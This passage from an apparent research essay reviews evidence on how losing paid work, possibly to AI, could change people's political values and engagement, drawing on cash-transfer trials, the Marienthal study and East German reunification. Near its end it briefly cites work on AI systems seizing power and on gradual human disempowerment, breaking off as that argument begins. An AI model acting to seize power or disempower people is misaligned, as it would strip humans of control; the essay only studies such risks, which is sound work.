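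Students are probably the closest thing to young retirees, since they have an accepted reason not to have a job. In the studies that Paul and colleagues combined, students scored only 0.18 standard deviations below employed people on the latent functions, and they had considerably more status and time structure than unemployed people. Being young and out of work is therefore not enough to produce the shortfall. But a university provides timetables and tasks much as an employer does, and most students expect to work later, so it is hard to know how they would feel about studying if it didn't lead to a job.

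### Does leaving work change what people value?

Jahoda thought that nearly any job would provide the five functions. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler were more interested in what people do at work. In *Work and Personality* (1983), they reported on American men they had first interviewed in 1964, about 700 of whom they interviewed again ten years later. They called work self-directed if it was complex, varied and loosely supervised, so that men had to use their own judgement. Men with such jobs valued independent thinking more, both for themselves and for their children, while men in routine, closely supervised jobs valued obedience more.

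Independent-minded men may choose independent work, so Kohn and Schooler used the second interviews to estimate effects in both directions. They found that complex work made men more flexible thinkers, and that flexible thinkers moved into more complex work over the decade. A man's job affected his flexibility about a quarter as much as his flexibility ten years earlier did. These estimates rely on a statistical model of cause and effect, so they are less secure than estimates based on a pension age.

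If Kohn and Schooler are right, what people would lose when they stop working depends on the jobs they had. Someone who ran a workshop would lose daily practice in making decisions, while someone who followed orders on an assembly line would lose practice in obeying. Other activities might also teach people to think for themselves. Kohn, Schooler and colleagues later found that self-directed schoolwork had similar effects on students.

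There is little sign that people's values change soon after they stop working. *Does Retirement Change What Individuals Value in Life?* followed 5,034 Dutch workers in their early sixties from 2015 to 2018. Compared with those who stayed in their careers, people who retired voluntarily came to care very slightly less about developing themselves, having status and contributing to society. Clark and Zhu also found little change in Australians' patience, attitudes to risk or main personality traits. But these people had worked for decades, so we can't assume that people who never work will have the same values.

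In *Out of Work, Out of Spirit?*, Mlynek, Muehlboeck and Steiber (2025) followed unemployed young people for a year and found that the longer they had been unemployed, the more they came to value work for its own sake. This fits Jahoda's theory that people miss what a job provides, and contradicts the worry that the young will stop wanting to work if they go without it for long enough. However, the increase was largest among those who had since found more interesting jobs than their previous ones, so the new jobs may have caused part of it.

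Opinions about welfare seem to respond more to losing a job. Yotam Margalit's *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (2013) followed a national sample of Americans through the financial crisis and found that those who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending. The effect was larger among Republicans than Democrats. Azzollini cites a study by Wiertz and Rodon in which people also became more favourable to redistribution after losing a job. An opinion so closely tied to someone's situation can change a lot even if most of their other political views don't.

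Retirement can change people's interests too. In Germany, people who have just retired are the group most in favour of raising the retirement age, according to *On the Political Feasibility of Increasing the Legal Retirement Age*. They won't have to work the extra years, and they can expect to draw a pension for longer than older retirees. They could favour this without having changed their minds about what is fair.

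In Margalit's study, the additional support for welfare faded as people's job prospects improved. That fits the settled dispositions model, but it would also happen if people's opinions followed their circumstances. The two explanations differ on what would happen if nobody found another job. If opinions follow circumstances, support for redistribution would stay high for as long as people were out of work.

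### When nobody is left to compare with

Like Keskintürk's study, all of these rely on comparisons made in societies where most adults still work. If everyone stopped working, some of the effects would probably disappear, and others might grow.

Suppose losing a job lowers a young person's chance of voting by 10 percentage points, four from losing contact with colleagues and six from the shame of being out of work when others are not. A study of job loss would find an effect of 10 points. If everyone lost their jobs, there might be no shame, and turnout would fall by only four points. But it could also fall by more than four, because unemployed people today can still pick up political news and habits from friends and relatives who work, and they would lose that if nobody worked.

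Regions with high unemployment are only a partial guide to a world where nobody works. Even with a quarter of the workforce unemployed, most people who want a job have one, and the rest can hope to get one. We have no good reason to assume that the stigma of joblessness would keep shrinking at the same rate until nobody worked. It could collapse much earlier, or people could still feel ashamed years after the jobs had gone.

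The benefits of retirement also depend on other people's work. Retirees, a powerful voting bloc in many countries, draw pensions that workers help pay for. Some of the help that Chinese retirees give their families may be needed only because their children have jobs. But it might be easier to start a club or see friends if everyone else were free too.

It is unclear whether people who had never worked would enjoy the same respect as pensioners. If pensioners have status because they have earned a rest, a 25-year-old who had never worked would not qualify. In the German study, Hetschko and colleagues found no sign that a long spell of unemployment just before retirement made people less satisfied once they retired, after allowing for other differences. This gives some reason for optimism, but most of these people had worked for years before becoming unemployed, and they retired at an age when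 nobody expected them to have a job.

How the end of work would affect young people's turnout depends largely on why unemployment discourages them from voting. If they never learn the habit because they have no older colleagues to learn it from, the end of work would have the same effect on every later cohort, unless they learned it somewhere else. If they stay home because they feel they have failed where their friends succeeded, the end of work might not reduce their turnout at all.

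## Experiments that pay people or change what they expect

People who lose a job usually lose income, colleagues and routine together, so studies of unemployment can't easily show which loss affects their politics. Experiments can change one thing at a time. Some researchers have given people money while leaving them free to work, and others have changed what people expect AI to do to jobs without changing the jobs themselves. Nobody has run a trial that makes people unemployable, and no ethics board would approve one.

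### A thousand dollars a month

In a trial by the American research organisation OpenResearch, two non-profits gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. A lottery decided who got the larger sum, so any lasting difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the money. According to the trial's analysis plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, participants had to be aged 21 to 40, with household incomes up to three times the federal poverty line.

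The trial tested the resource model, a standard theory of why richer people vote more. According to this theory, politics takes time and money, and affluent people have more of both to spare. Broockman (2024) pointed out that recipients had more money and more free time, so under the theory they should have become more politically active.

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found no effect on turnout or other political engagement. The results rule out an effect as large as the usual association between income and turnout would predict, but not a small one. With the study's group sizes and turnout near 50%, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points. Accounting for people's earlier voting would narrow that margin, but the study could still have missed a rise of a point or two.

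Political preferences mostly stayed the same too. Americans with higher incomes tend to be more conservative on economic questions, but an extra $12,000 a year did not make recipients noticeably more conservative, and the researchers could again rule out a shift as large as the usual income-related difference. Trust in government, polarisation and support for democracy did not change either. But recipients felt slightly warmer towards their own and other racial groups, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. They also thought better of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. The researchers suspect that people in a better mood judged more kindly in general.

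There was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, both for individuals and for society, and even as a condition for getting government help. People who worry that free money will destroy the work ethic would expect the opposite. But these recipients still lived among people who worked for a living. Some may have wanted to show that they were not the kind of person who takes money for nothing, which would make little sense if nobody had a job.

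In interviews, nearly all recipients said the money had not changed how politically active they were. Those who had become more active often credited something else, such as the people they knew. One woman started going to political events after she befriended a politically active person while volunteering at a health clinic. This fits the Swedish finding that unemployed people still voted more if their former colleagues had been keen voters. Money may give people more time for politics without bringing them into contact with others who take part.

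The payments also gave recipients no particular reason to vote, because they knew the money came from a charity and would stop after three years whoever won the election. Millions of people who depended on a state payment for life would have a great deal at stake in each election. A study of a thousand people scattered across two states can't show whether such a group would organise to defend its income, as pensioners do.

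### The same money with fewer conditions

A Finnish trial did almost the reverse of the American one, changing the rules attached to the money but keeping the amount about the same. In January 2017 the government moved 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people from a conditional benefit to a basic income of €560 a month for two years. They could keep the basic income if they found a job or stopped looking for one. The comparison group was more than 173,000 people on the ordinary benefit.

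*Policy feedback and voter turnout*, by Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, matched participants in the basic income experiment to electronic voting records, which covered about a third of them. In the local elections of April 2017, turnout was 36% in the comparison group and about 3 percentage points higher among people with a basic income. The margin of error was slightly larger than the estimated effect, so by the usual statistical standard the average difference could be due to chance.

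The effect was clearer among people who vote sometimes. Hirvonen and colleagues used traits such as age and education to predict how likely each person was to vote. Turnout rose by 6.5 points in the middle half of the sample and hardly changed in the least likely and most likely quarters. Two years later, after the payments had ended, the middle group was still 4.9 points more likely to vote in a national election. By 2021 the estimate had fallen to 3.3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

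Turnout rose by 5.4 points among people who were unemployed for more than nine months of 2017 and fell slightly, if it changed at all, among those who were employed for that long. If extra income had caused the overall rise, the increase should have been largest among people who found work, because only they ended up with more money than the comparison group. The gap between the two estimates could be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence against the income explanation. But basic-income recipients also trusted parliament, politicians and other people more, and felt more able to influence society. Hirvonen and colleagues think that people vote more when the state stops making them prove that they deserve help.

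That would also explain part of the German finding that unemployed people became more satisfied when they retired, since pensioners don't have to justify themselves to a caseworker. I find the idea plausible, but the evidence for trust comes from a telephone survey that only 28% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered. The basic income also left some conditions in place. Many recipients claimed other benefits that required them to look for work, and 65% of them drew up an employment plan in the first year, against 70% of the comparison group.

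The American and Finnish results may not conflict, because a true effect of two points would fit both. If the difference is real, the most likely explanation is who paid. Broockman and colleagues note that government payments have affected people's politics in other studies, and Hirvonen and colleagues cite research finding that Alaska's yearly oil dividend raises turnout. When people no longer work, most of them would presumably get their income from a government or from whoever owned the machines. The Finnish trial suggests that the rules attached to that income, as well as its amount, could affect voting.

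### Parents who stayed the same and children who did not

A three-year trial of adults can't show how money affects people who grow up with it. A better test comes from western North Carolina, where the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in the 1990s and began sharing part of the profits among all its members. A long-running study of children's mental health happened to be following both Cherokee families and neighbouring families who received nothing. Hirvonen and colleagues put the payments at about $4,700 a year. Members didn't have to earn them, and they had no fixed end date.

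Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2020), in *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations*, looked up whether parents and their children voted in American elections. The payments did not affect whether parents voted, but they made children from initially poorer families more likely to vote as adults. This substantially narrowed the turnout gap between people from poorer and better-off homes.

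The parents' result agrees with the OpenResearch trial, although the Cherokee payments were permanent and many of the parents would have been older than the OpenResearch recipients. The children's result suggests cohort formation. Researchers who checked on adults five years after the payments began would have concluded that money doesn't affect voting. Twenty years later, the payments' effect would appear as a difference between cohorts, and turnout would keep rising as those children replaced older voters. The children of OpenResearch's recipients may also vote more one day, though the payments lasted only three years, a small part of a childhood.

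Akee and colleagues attribute the change to what children learn and how they develop long before they can vote. *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers* reviews other research that linked casino payments to more schooling, better mental health and better relationships between parents and children. Any of these could make someone more likely to vote as an adult.

Money might not do the same for children after the end of work. The review also cites a study which found that casino payments did not change whether parents worked, so these children had more money and parents with jobs. They could also expect schooling to lead to a career. If some of them stayed in school for that reason, and became voters there, a guaranteed income might do less for children who expected no career. But poverty seems to have been what held the poorer children back, and a generous income for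 every family would remove it whether or not anyone worked.

Even in the best case, the benefit would arrive slowly. If adult lives last sixty years, as in the earlier example, people born after the payments began would make up none of the electorate for the first 18 years and a third of it after 38. Long before then, adults whose voting habits the money had not changed might write the rules on who owns the machines and who gets an income.

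### Reading that AI will replace workers

Adults may respond more to being told that nobody will need their work than to being paid. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) first analyzed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, even after the researchers controlled for their politics and background.

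The view was common but not strongly held. The average answer was 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. The data came from 2021, before chatbots became popular. People who are unhappy with democracy may also be gloomy about technology, so the survey can't show which attitude leads to the other.

In experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States, Granulo and colleagues had each person read about a future in which AI either replaces workers or creates jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in decisions about AI. The researchers conclude that fear of job losses can damage support for democracy before the jobs disappear, according to *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), an announcement from LMU,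 the Munich university where Granulo works.

I would put it less strongly, because the experiments compared a bleak future with a hopeful one, and the gap may come partly from people whom the hopeful text reassured. The experiments also measured reactions to something people had just read, and those reactions may not last. According to a statement from the University of Vienna, where Raff and Fuchs work, the study did not examine the psychology behind the effect. People may give up on politics because they think the outcome is already decided, or because they blame politicians for letting it happen, and those who blame politicians might be easier to mobilise later.

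A larger experiment had a neutral comparison group and a follow-up. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned people to read either no statement or an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. They then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether respondents would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

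Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added to or subtracted from these shares.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
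| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change |

The pessimistic statement made people want more government action but did not clearly change their willingness to act themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the British and American experiments, in which people who read about replacement were less willing to take part than people who read about new jobs. In Battiston's experiment, the optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign.

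The two studies may disagree because all of Battiston's politicians promised to do something. The pessimist promised to protect workers, whereas the job losses in the other study may have looked impossible to prevent. The researchers also measured different things, and signing a petition sounds like less work than joining in decisions about technology. From these two studies, we can't say whether fear of replacement makes people withdraw from politics.

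People's stated willingness to act is also a poor guide to what they do. About 43% of Battiston's whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% signed when the survey gave them a link at the end. People who tell researchers that they would, or would not, engage with the politics of AI may also act differently.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining differences in policy opinions between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, they would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's 6.7-point effect if it had lasted in full, but they could have missed an effect half that size. Much else had happened by then, including the election of Donald Trump and the collapse of the German government.

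A short text may have little effect partly because people have already heard the message. Two-thirds of those who read no statement expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. More personal messages may work differently. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that people who already see AI as a substitute for workers favour these taxes and regulations, as well as restrictions on immigration. People may thus respond to the threat by trying to keep their jobs, which would no longer be possible once machines did the work more cheaply.

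Real job losses would also be harder to forget than a text, because an unemployed person is reminded of the loss every weekday morning. The Americans who came to support welfare more when they lost their jobs in the financial crisis kept some of that support until their prospects improved. The fading in Battiston's experiment is therefore poor evidence that opinions would return to normal after the end of work.

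The statements may affect people outside the workforce differently. Overall, they moved people away from the most optimistic and pessimistic petitions and towards the balanced one. But among over-65s, and among people not in employment, education or training, they pushed people further apart. The researchers compared many subgroups, and some differences will have appeared by chance, so I would want to see this result repeated before relying on it.

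### What people would want in return for leaving work

In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked people how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs. The survey covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Because it was a survey rather than an experiment, it can show what people say they want but not what would happen if they got it.

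Jacobs starts from a simple model. Someone is indifferent between working and leaving when the payment they get for leaving equals

salary + (non-monetary value of work − non-monetary value of life without it) ÷ value of an extra unit of money

Besides pay, work gives people things such as purpose, company and status. Someone who gets more of these from their job than they would outside it will want more than their salary to leave, while someone who would rather have the free time will accept less.

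Most people said they would leave their job in exchange for their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. The share who would stay was similar among low earners (21%) and high earners (22%), so attachment to work is not limited to high earners. Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most about work and asked what they would do if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their job.

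| What they value most about work | Share of workers | What most of them would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning and contributing | 33% | Volunteering or caregiving (57%) |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | Leisure or travel (79%) |
| Company and belonging | 23% | Volunteering or caregiving (51%) |
| Status and recognition | 17% | Other formal work, such as a new job or business (55%) |

The survey probably underestimates the share of workers who mainly value pay. Nearly a third of these workers gave their top score to more than one motive, and Jacobs broke ties in favour of whichever motive fewer people rated that highly. Workers who gave the maximum rating to both pay and another motive were never counted as mainly valuing pay. The Indian respondents were also unusually urban and well educated, because the survey was online.

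Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary after large job losses but might not make up for everything people get from work. The figures support that doubt for the fifth of workers who would refuse 120% of their salary to leave their jobs, but less well for everyone else. The median worker who mainly values purpose would leave for 80% of their salary, compared with 70% for those who mainly value pay and 60% for those who mainly value status. Someone earning $50,000 who leaves for 80% gives up $10,000 a year to stop working. By Jacobs's own model, such a person expects life without the job to be better, money aside.

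Workers who mainly value pay were the most in favour of redistribution and the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. But in the other three groups, pessimism rose more steeply with the expectation that AI would damage jobs in their own industry, and workers who expected this were also more likely to think the political system is rigged. Jacobs suggests that this is why welfare payments have often failed to prevent a backlash against automation. The same pattern could arise if people who already distrust politics expect the worst from AI, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

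People's answers also depend on what they imagine everyone else would be doing. Someone who imagines leaving a job today expects to be free on weekday afternoons while their friends are at the office, and might value that time more if everybody were free. People who care most about status might value it much less if nobody worked. They asked for the smallest payments to leave their jobs, but more than half of them planned to look for another job or start a business, and there would be no other jobs to find after the end of work.

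## Places where everyone's economic life changed together

Marienthal and East Germany offer a better test of how fixed adults' views are than studies of individual job loss, because most people's circumstances there changed at once. In Marienthal, the Austrian village where Jahoda began her research on unemployment, the factory closed around 1930 and left most families without a wage. In East Germany, a new economic system replaced the old one for people of every age in 1990. Marienthal is closer to a society where people no longer work, but the evidence from East Germany is much better.

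### How psychologists studied an unemployed village

Marienthal had about 1,500 inhabitants and had grown up around a textile factory. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, wrote that all but eighty people there were out of work. *The Marienthal Study*, from the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, instead reports that about half of the workers were unemployed and three-quarters of families were affected. Either way, some families still had a wage, and people in nearby villages still had jobs.

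The fieldwork for Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* (1933) lasted from November 1931 to May 1932. Ten psychologists spent about 120 working days in the village, according to the introduction to a later edition. They used no questionnaire. Each had to do something useful for the villagers, such as handing out clothes, teaching sewing or gymnastics, or giving medical advice, and afterwards wrote down what they had heard. They also collected library records, newspaper subscriptions, club membership figures, household accounts and sheets on which people noted how they had spent the day.

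Some of the researchers' methods would trouble a modern ethics board. When they suspected mothers of exaggerating how poor their families' meals were, they had the doctor accuse the mothers of mistreating their children, then compared the mothers' protests with their earlier answers. They also sent students into the village's political groups as organisers, which could have changed the political life they were trying to measure. Most of the original papers have disappeared, so nobody can check the results against them.

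### What people gave up

Marienthal had been a stronghold of the Social Democrats, with a workers' library, many clubs and high election turnout. After the factory closed, people had far more time to read, but loans from the free library fell by half. Lazarsfeld reported that they left newspapers unread even when they were free, and resigned from political organisations that no longer charged a fee. Between 1927 and 1930, subscriptions to the political *Arbeiter-Zeitung* fell by 60%, and those to a lighter daily, *Das Kleine Blatt*, by 27%. Some of that decline may predate the closure, but the difference between the papers suggests that people were losing interest in politics as well as saving money.

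The cremation society and the cycling club gained members because they offered financial benefits such as insurance, so the villagers could evidently still organise when they got something for it. A union had little to offer once the factory had shut and it could no longer strike. But a lack of benefits can't explain why people stopped borrowing free books, so they seem to have lost energy as well as reasons to take part. They also denounced one another to the authorities more often each year, and Lazarsfeld thought that private quarrels were replacing political ones.

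The best-known finding is that the men lost track of time. The researchers noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often, so they hid and timed passers-by with a stopwatch. Men could hardly say how they had spent the day. *The Marienthal investigation* (Oeser, 1939) reports that 88 out of 100 men carried no watch and that families were late even for meals. Women were just as poor, but running a household still filled their day. Poverty alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the men lost track of time. Having unpaid work that other people depended on may have protected the women.

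The researchers also sorted households by how they were coping. Unbroken households still made plans and tried to improve their position. Resigned households had limited their wants to what they could just about afford. Broken households had given up, and the book divides them into the despairing and the apathetic. Lazarsfeld and Oeser published very different counts of the households in these groups.

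| Response | Share in Lazarsfeld's report | Share in Oeser's summary | Average monthly income (Lazarsfeld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 14% | 23% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned | 47% | 69% | 30 schillings |
| Broken | 39% | 8% | 23 schillings |

The typology came from a close study of about a hundred families, whereas Oeser's figures cover all families, which may explain the difference. Resignation was the most common response in both counts. The share of families that had collapsed matters a good deal, but the surviving evidence isn't enough to tell whether it was two in five or fewer than one in ten.

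The last column makes it hard to apply Marienthal to a rich society without work. People there lived on about one schilling a day. Seven in ten ate meat at most once a week, usually horse, and half of all suppers were just coffee and a little bread. Unemployment relief shrank the longer someone was out of work, so Lazarsfeld expected more households to break. If 11 schillings a month separated the unbroken from the broken, a decent guaranteed income might have prevented much of the damage. But the more resourceful families may also have been better at finding money, in which case their income was partly a result of how they coped.

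### Apathy, protest and the hopes of the left

Most of the researchers and villagers were Social Democrats. Otto Bauer, the party's leading thinker, talked the team out of studying workers' leisure and suggested Marienthal instead. Socialists were then debating whether long unemployment made workers revolutionary or apathetic. Most of the money came from the American Rockefeller Foundation, with some from Vienna's Chamber of Labour, which the party controlled. Migrant Knowledge (2020) notes that the socialist backers hoped the study would expose the failings of capitalism.

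Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, places the Marienthal research on unemployment within Austro-Marxism, whose followers wanted to create a model working class before socialism arrived. The research team shared this aim but found that unemployment undid such efforts. Clavey argues that the study gave support to people who saw the unemployed as unreliable allies, as likely to become reactionaries as revolutionaries.

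A historian of unemployment in Weimar Germany has objected that collective protest may have happened even though the book does not mention it. In this historian's view, middle-class observers expected the poor to suffer passively and overlooked anything else. The objection has some force, because villagers involved in illegal or extremist politics had good reason to hide it from visiting Social Democrats, and protest outside formal organisations would not appear in membership lists.

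However, these observers cared about protest, since many on the left were hoping to find it. The falls in library loans and subscriptions also come from records rather than impressions. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) cites a 1938 review of over a hundred studies from the Depression, which also found that unemployment led to apathy rather than radicalism. Lazarsfeld co-wrote that review, so it is not entirely independent. There is good evidence that people retreated from organised politics, but much weaker evidence that nobody protested.

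### Giving people jobs again

Jahoda went back to Marienthal late in 1933 and concluded that only work of some kind could counter the resignation. She later studied a self-help scheme for unemployed Welsh miners, who distinguished between real work and a substitute for it. The scheme's organiser told her that publishing her report would destroy his life's work, and she withheld it for decades. If work ends, the only jobs left may be ones created for the sake of the people who do them, so it is important to know whether people benefit from such jobs.

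Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, where Austria's employment service ran a job guarantee from October 2020 to March 2024. Any resident unemployed for at least nine months could join. After about eight weeks of training, participants got help finding a subsidised job with an ordinary employer. Those who didn't find one were offered a job at a new social enterprise. Its work included childcare, gardening, carpentry and planning a bike trail, and it adapted jobs to people's health and interests. Participation was voluntary, but nobody who was offered a job turned it down.

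Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme as an experiment. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education and similar traits, then chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the early group had jobs and the late group had just begun training. Average monthly income was about €1,280 in the early group and €888 in the late one.

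The survey measured financial strain and Jahoda's five functions of work on scales from 0 to 1. The early group scored 0.20 better on financial strain, 0.14 higher on feeling recognised by others and 0.11 higher on activity. It also scored 0.05 to 0.09 higher on social contact, collective purpose and time structure, but these differences could be due to chance. Only about half of the extra days since the programme began were spent in employment, so the effect of having a job may be roughly twice as large.

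Time structure improved least, which is odd because it was the most famous loss in the 1930s. One likely reason is that the late group had already started training and so had a timetable too. Expecting a job may also have narrowed some differences. Both groups rated their social status about the same, but people still waiting for a job already seemed to feel better than long-term unemployed people in similar towns. Only about a third of the people approached in those towns answered, which makes this comparison less reliable.

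Kasy and Lehner found no change in a combined measure of patience, attitudes to risk, altruism, trust and willingness to return favours. They had expected none, and took the result as a sign that participants weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The combined estimate is fairly precise, but the estimate for trust alone is imprecise because only 42 people answered those questions, and a rise or fall of 0.15 would have been easy to miss. They did not measure voting or party membership, so the experiment can't show whether work would have revived the kind of politics that Marienthal lost.

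The programme also tested reversing individual job loss rather than a shared loss like the closure of 1930. It had a few dozen participants in a labour force of about 4,000, where most people already had jobs. Participants gained income and work at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Even so, it is encouraging that they felt more recognised in jobs that mostly existed because the government had paid for them, without much demand from employers. We don't know whether such a job would still earn respect if all jobs were like that.

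### East Germans after reunification

Germany was divided after the Second World War and reunited in October 1990, when the West's political and economic system replaced the East's almost at once. Researchers can use West Germans as a comparison group to estimate what easterners might have thought without communism, because the dividing line depended mainly on where the Allied armies stood and incomes in the two parts had been nearly the same before the war.

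*Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2006) used a German household panel. Respondents answered the same questions in 1997 and 2002 about whether the state or private providers should be responsible for people's financial security when they were unemployed, ill, old, in need of care or supporting a family. In 1997, easterners were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than similar westerners to choose the state, depending on the question.

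The gap between easterners and westerners was largest among the old. Easterners born after 1975 were only 3 to 11 points more likely than westerners of the same age to favour the state, while those born in 1930 or earlier were 21 to 49 points more likely. Ageing alone can't easily explain this, because in the West older people favoured the state less than younger ones did. The obvious explanation is that older easterners had lived under communism for longer.

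Some of the gap probably has other causes. About a quarter of it disappeared when Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for the public money flowing to the poorer eastern states. The first survey also came seven years after reunification, when unemployment in the East was about twice as high as in the West. An easterner who was 55 in 1990 might have come to rely on the state because of communism, or because their factory closed and nobody else would hire someone that old. The researchers controlled for people's income and employment in the survey year, but not for everything that had happened to them since 1990.

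About 3 million people also left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed may already have been more supportive of the state. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that such a difference should have persisted in the same individuals, but their views moved closer to those of westerners. Selection therefore doesn't explain everything, though it could still account for part of the original gap.

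### How much of the convergence came from changed minds

Between 1997 and 2002, the gap between easterners' and westerners' views shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln assumed it would keep shrinking at the same rate and predicted that the two groups would think alike 20 to 40 years after reunification, or within one to two generations.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln repeated the calculation using only people who had answered in both years. Nobody joins or leaves this group, so any narrowing of the gap within it must come from changed answers. Any additional narrowing in the full sample can be put down to changes in who was in the sample. The estimated convergence was on average 35% smaller among people who answered twice than in the full sample, so they attributed about two-thirds of the full-sample convergence to people changing their minds and one-third to cohort replacement.

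That split is rough. The two estimates were almost identical on unemployment, which would mean replacement contributed nothing, but on support for families the estimate fell by 63%. Some people were missing from one of the surveys because they had stopped answering, not because they had died or been too young. Part of the convergence also came from westerners, who became more favourable to the state on three of the five questions.

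The panel repeated the questions in 2017, and a later analysis found that convergence had slowed greatly. On responsibility for the sick, the gap was still 9.8 points, having narrowed by only 1.5 points in fifteen years. At that rate of 0.1 points a year, it would take another 98 years to close. The same calculation gives 144 years for old age and 208 for people who need care. These figures are no more reliable than the original forecast, because they also come from extending a straight line through two surveys. But they show how badly such a forecast can go wrong if people adapt quickly at first and then stop.

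The source of the convergence also changed. Between 2002 and 2017, the gap on unemployment narrowed by 6.8 points in the full sample but by only 0.5 points among the 2,327 people who answered all three times. Nearly all of the later convergence therefore came from changes in who was in the sample, mainly younger cohorts replacing older ones.

Those 2,327 people gave a third answer, which the first study lacked. Their views on unemployment, illness and care had moved closer together by 2002 and were still about as close in 2017. If they had only departed briefly from a stable baseline, as the settled dispositions model predicts, the gap should have widened again. It seems that a change in the whole society can, at least for a while afterwards, shift adults' views for good. The surveys can't show how much people had already changed between 1990 and 1997, which may have been the most important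 years.

### What parents pass on

If cohort replacement now accounts for most of the narrowing, the gap should close once everyone who remembers East Germany has died. This assumes that people born after reunification start out with the same views in both parts of the country. In 2017 the panel included about 870 people born in the 1990s. Those with at least one parent who had lived in East Germany were more likely to want the state to support families and the old. On the other three questions, the differences were too small to be sure of. Being born in an eastern state made no clear difference once the analysis allowed for where the parents came from.

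The researchers attributed this to transmission within families. Young people were more likely to favour the state on all five questions if at least one of their parents did. That fits the explanation, but parents and children also share a home, and the analysis did not control for family income during childhood. Most people born in the East have eastern parents, so the small sample also makes it hard to separate the influence of parents from that of schools and neighbours. Stefan Svallfors, using a different set of surveys that ended in 2006, found no difference between young easterners and westerners. Family transmission is the best explanation for the 2017 results, but it has not been proven.

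Forecasts change a lot if parents pass on even part of their views to their children. Suppose easterners start out 20 points more favourable to the state than westerners, nobody changes their mind as an adult, adult life lasts sixty years, cohorts are of equal size, and people have children at 30. The table compares the results if children inherit none of their parents' difference from westerners and if they inherit half.

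| Years after reunification | Gap if children inherit none | Gap if children inherit half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 30 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 60 | 0 points | 7.5 points |

After thirty years, half of the adults are new. If they inherit half of their parents' 20-point difference from westerners, they are 10 points more favourable than westerners, and the average gap is 15 points. After sixty years, the original adults have all died, but their children still differ by 10 points and their grandchildren by 5. A forecaster who knew only the speed of generational turnover would expect the gap to have disappeared by then.

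Values passed from parents to children could slow the effects of the end of work in the same way. In the earlier example where only the young lost access to jobs, people who had never worked made up half of adults after thirty years. If their parents had taught them to value hard work and financial independence, their views might be closer to those of older people than their lack of work experience would suggest. Children might also grow up ashamed of not having jobs, even though those jobs no longer existed.

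We can't learn from East Germany how long that would last, because its people moved from one society that expected adults to work to another. Even those who lost their jobs could usually hope that they or their children would find new ones. Young easterners could inherit a belief in state support and still train for the same careers as everyone else. A belief in the value of paid work may be harder to pass on where people no longer work, because children learn it partly by watching their parents go to work and expecting to work themselves.

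## Political and economic arguments about influence without labour

A belief can pass from parents to children for generations without affecting what a society does. When Marienthal's factory shut, the union could no longer strike, whatever its members still believed. Several writers now argue that AI could take away almost everyone's power to influence others by withholding their labour. Opinion polls would show people wanting much the same things as before, but companies and governments would have less reason to provide them.

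*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, separates three kinds of loss. Domination means someone holds illegitimate power over you, incapacitation means you can no longer build a decent life, and disenfranchisement means humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops. Someone who lives comfortably on a payment the government could stop at will might be dominated without being incapacitated. Bales was writing about AI systems that seize power, and by his definition a human dictator's decisions would still count as human influence. So if a few owners or officials decided everything, ordinary people could lose their influence long before humanity did.

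### Why being needed gives people influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a detailed case that people could lose influence without any AI system trying to take it from them. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
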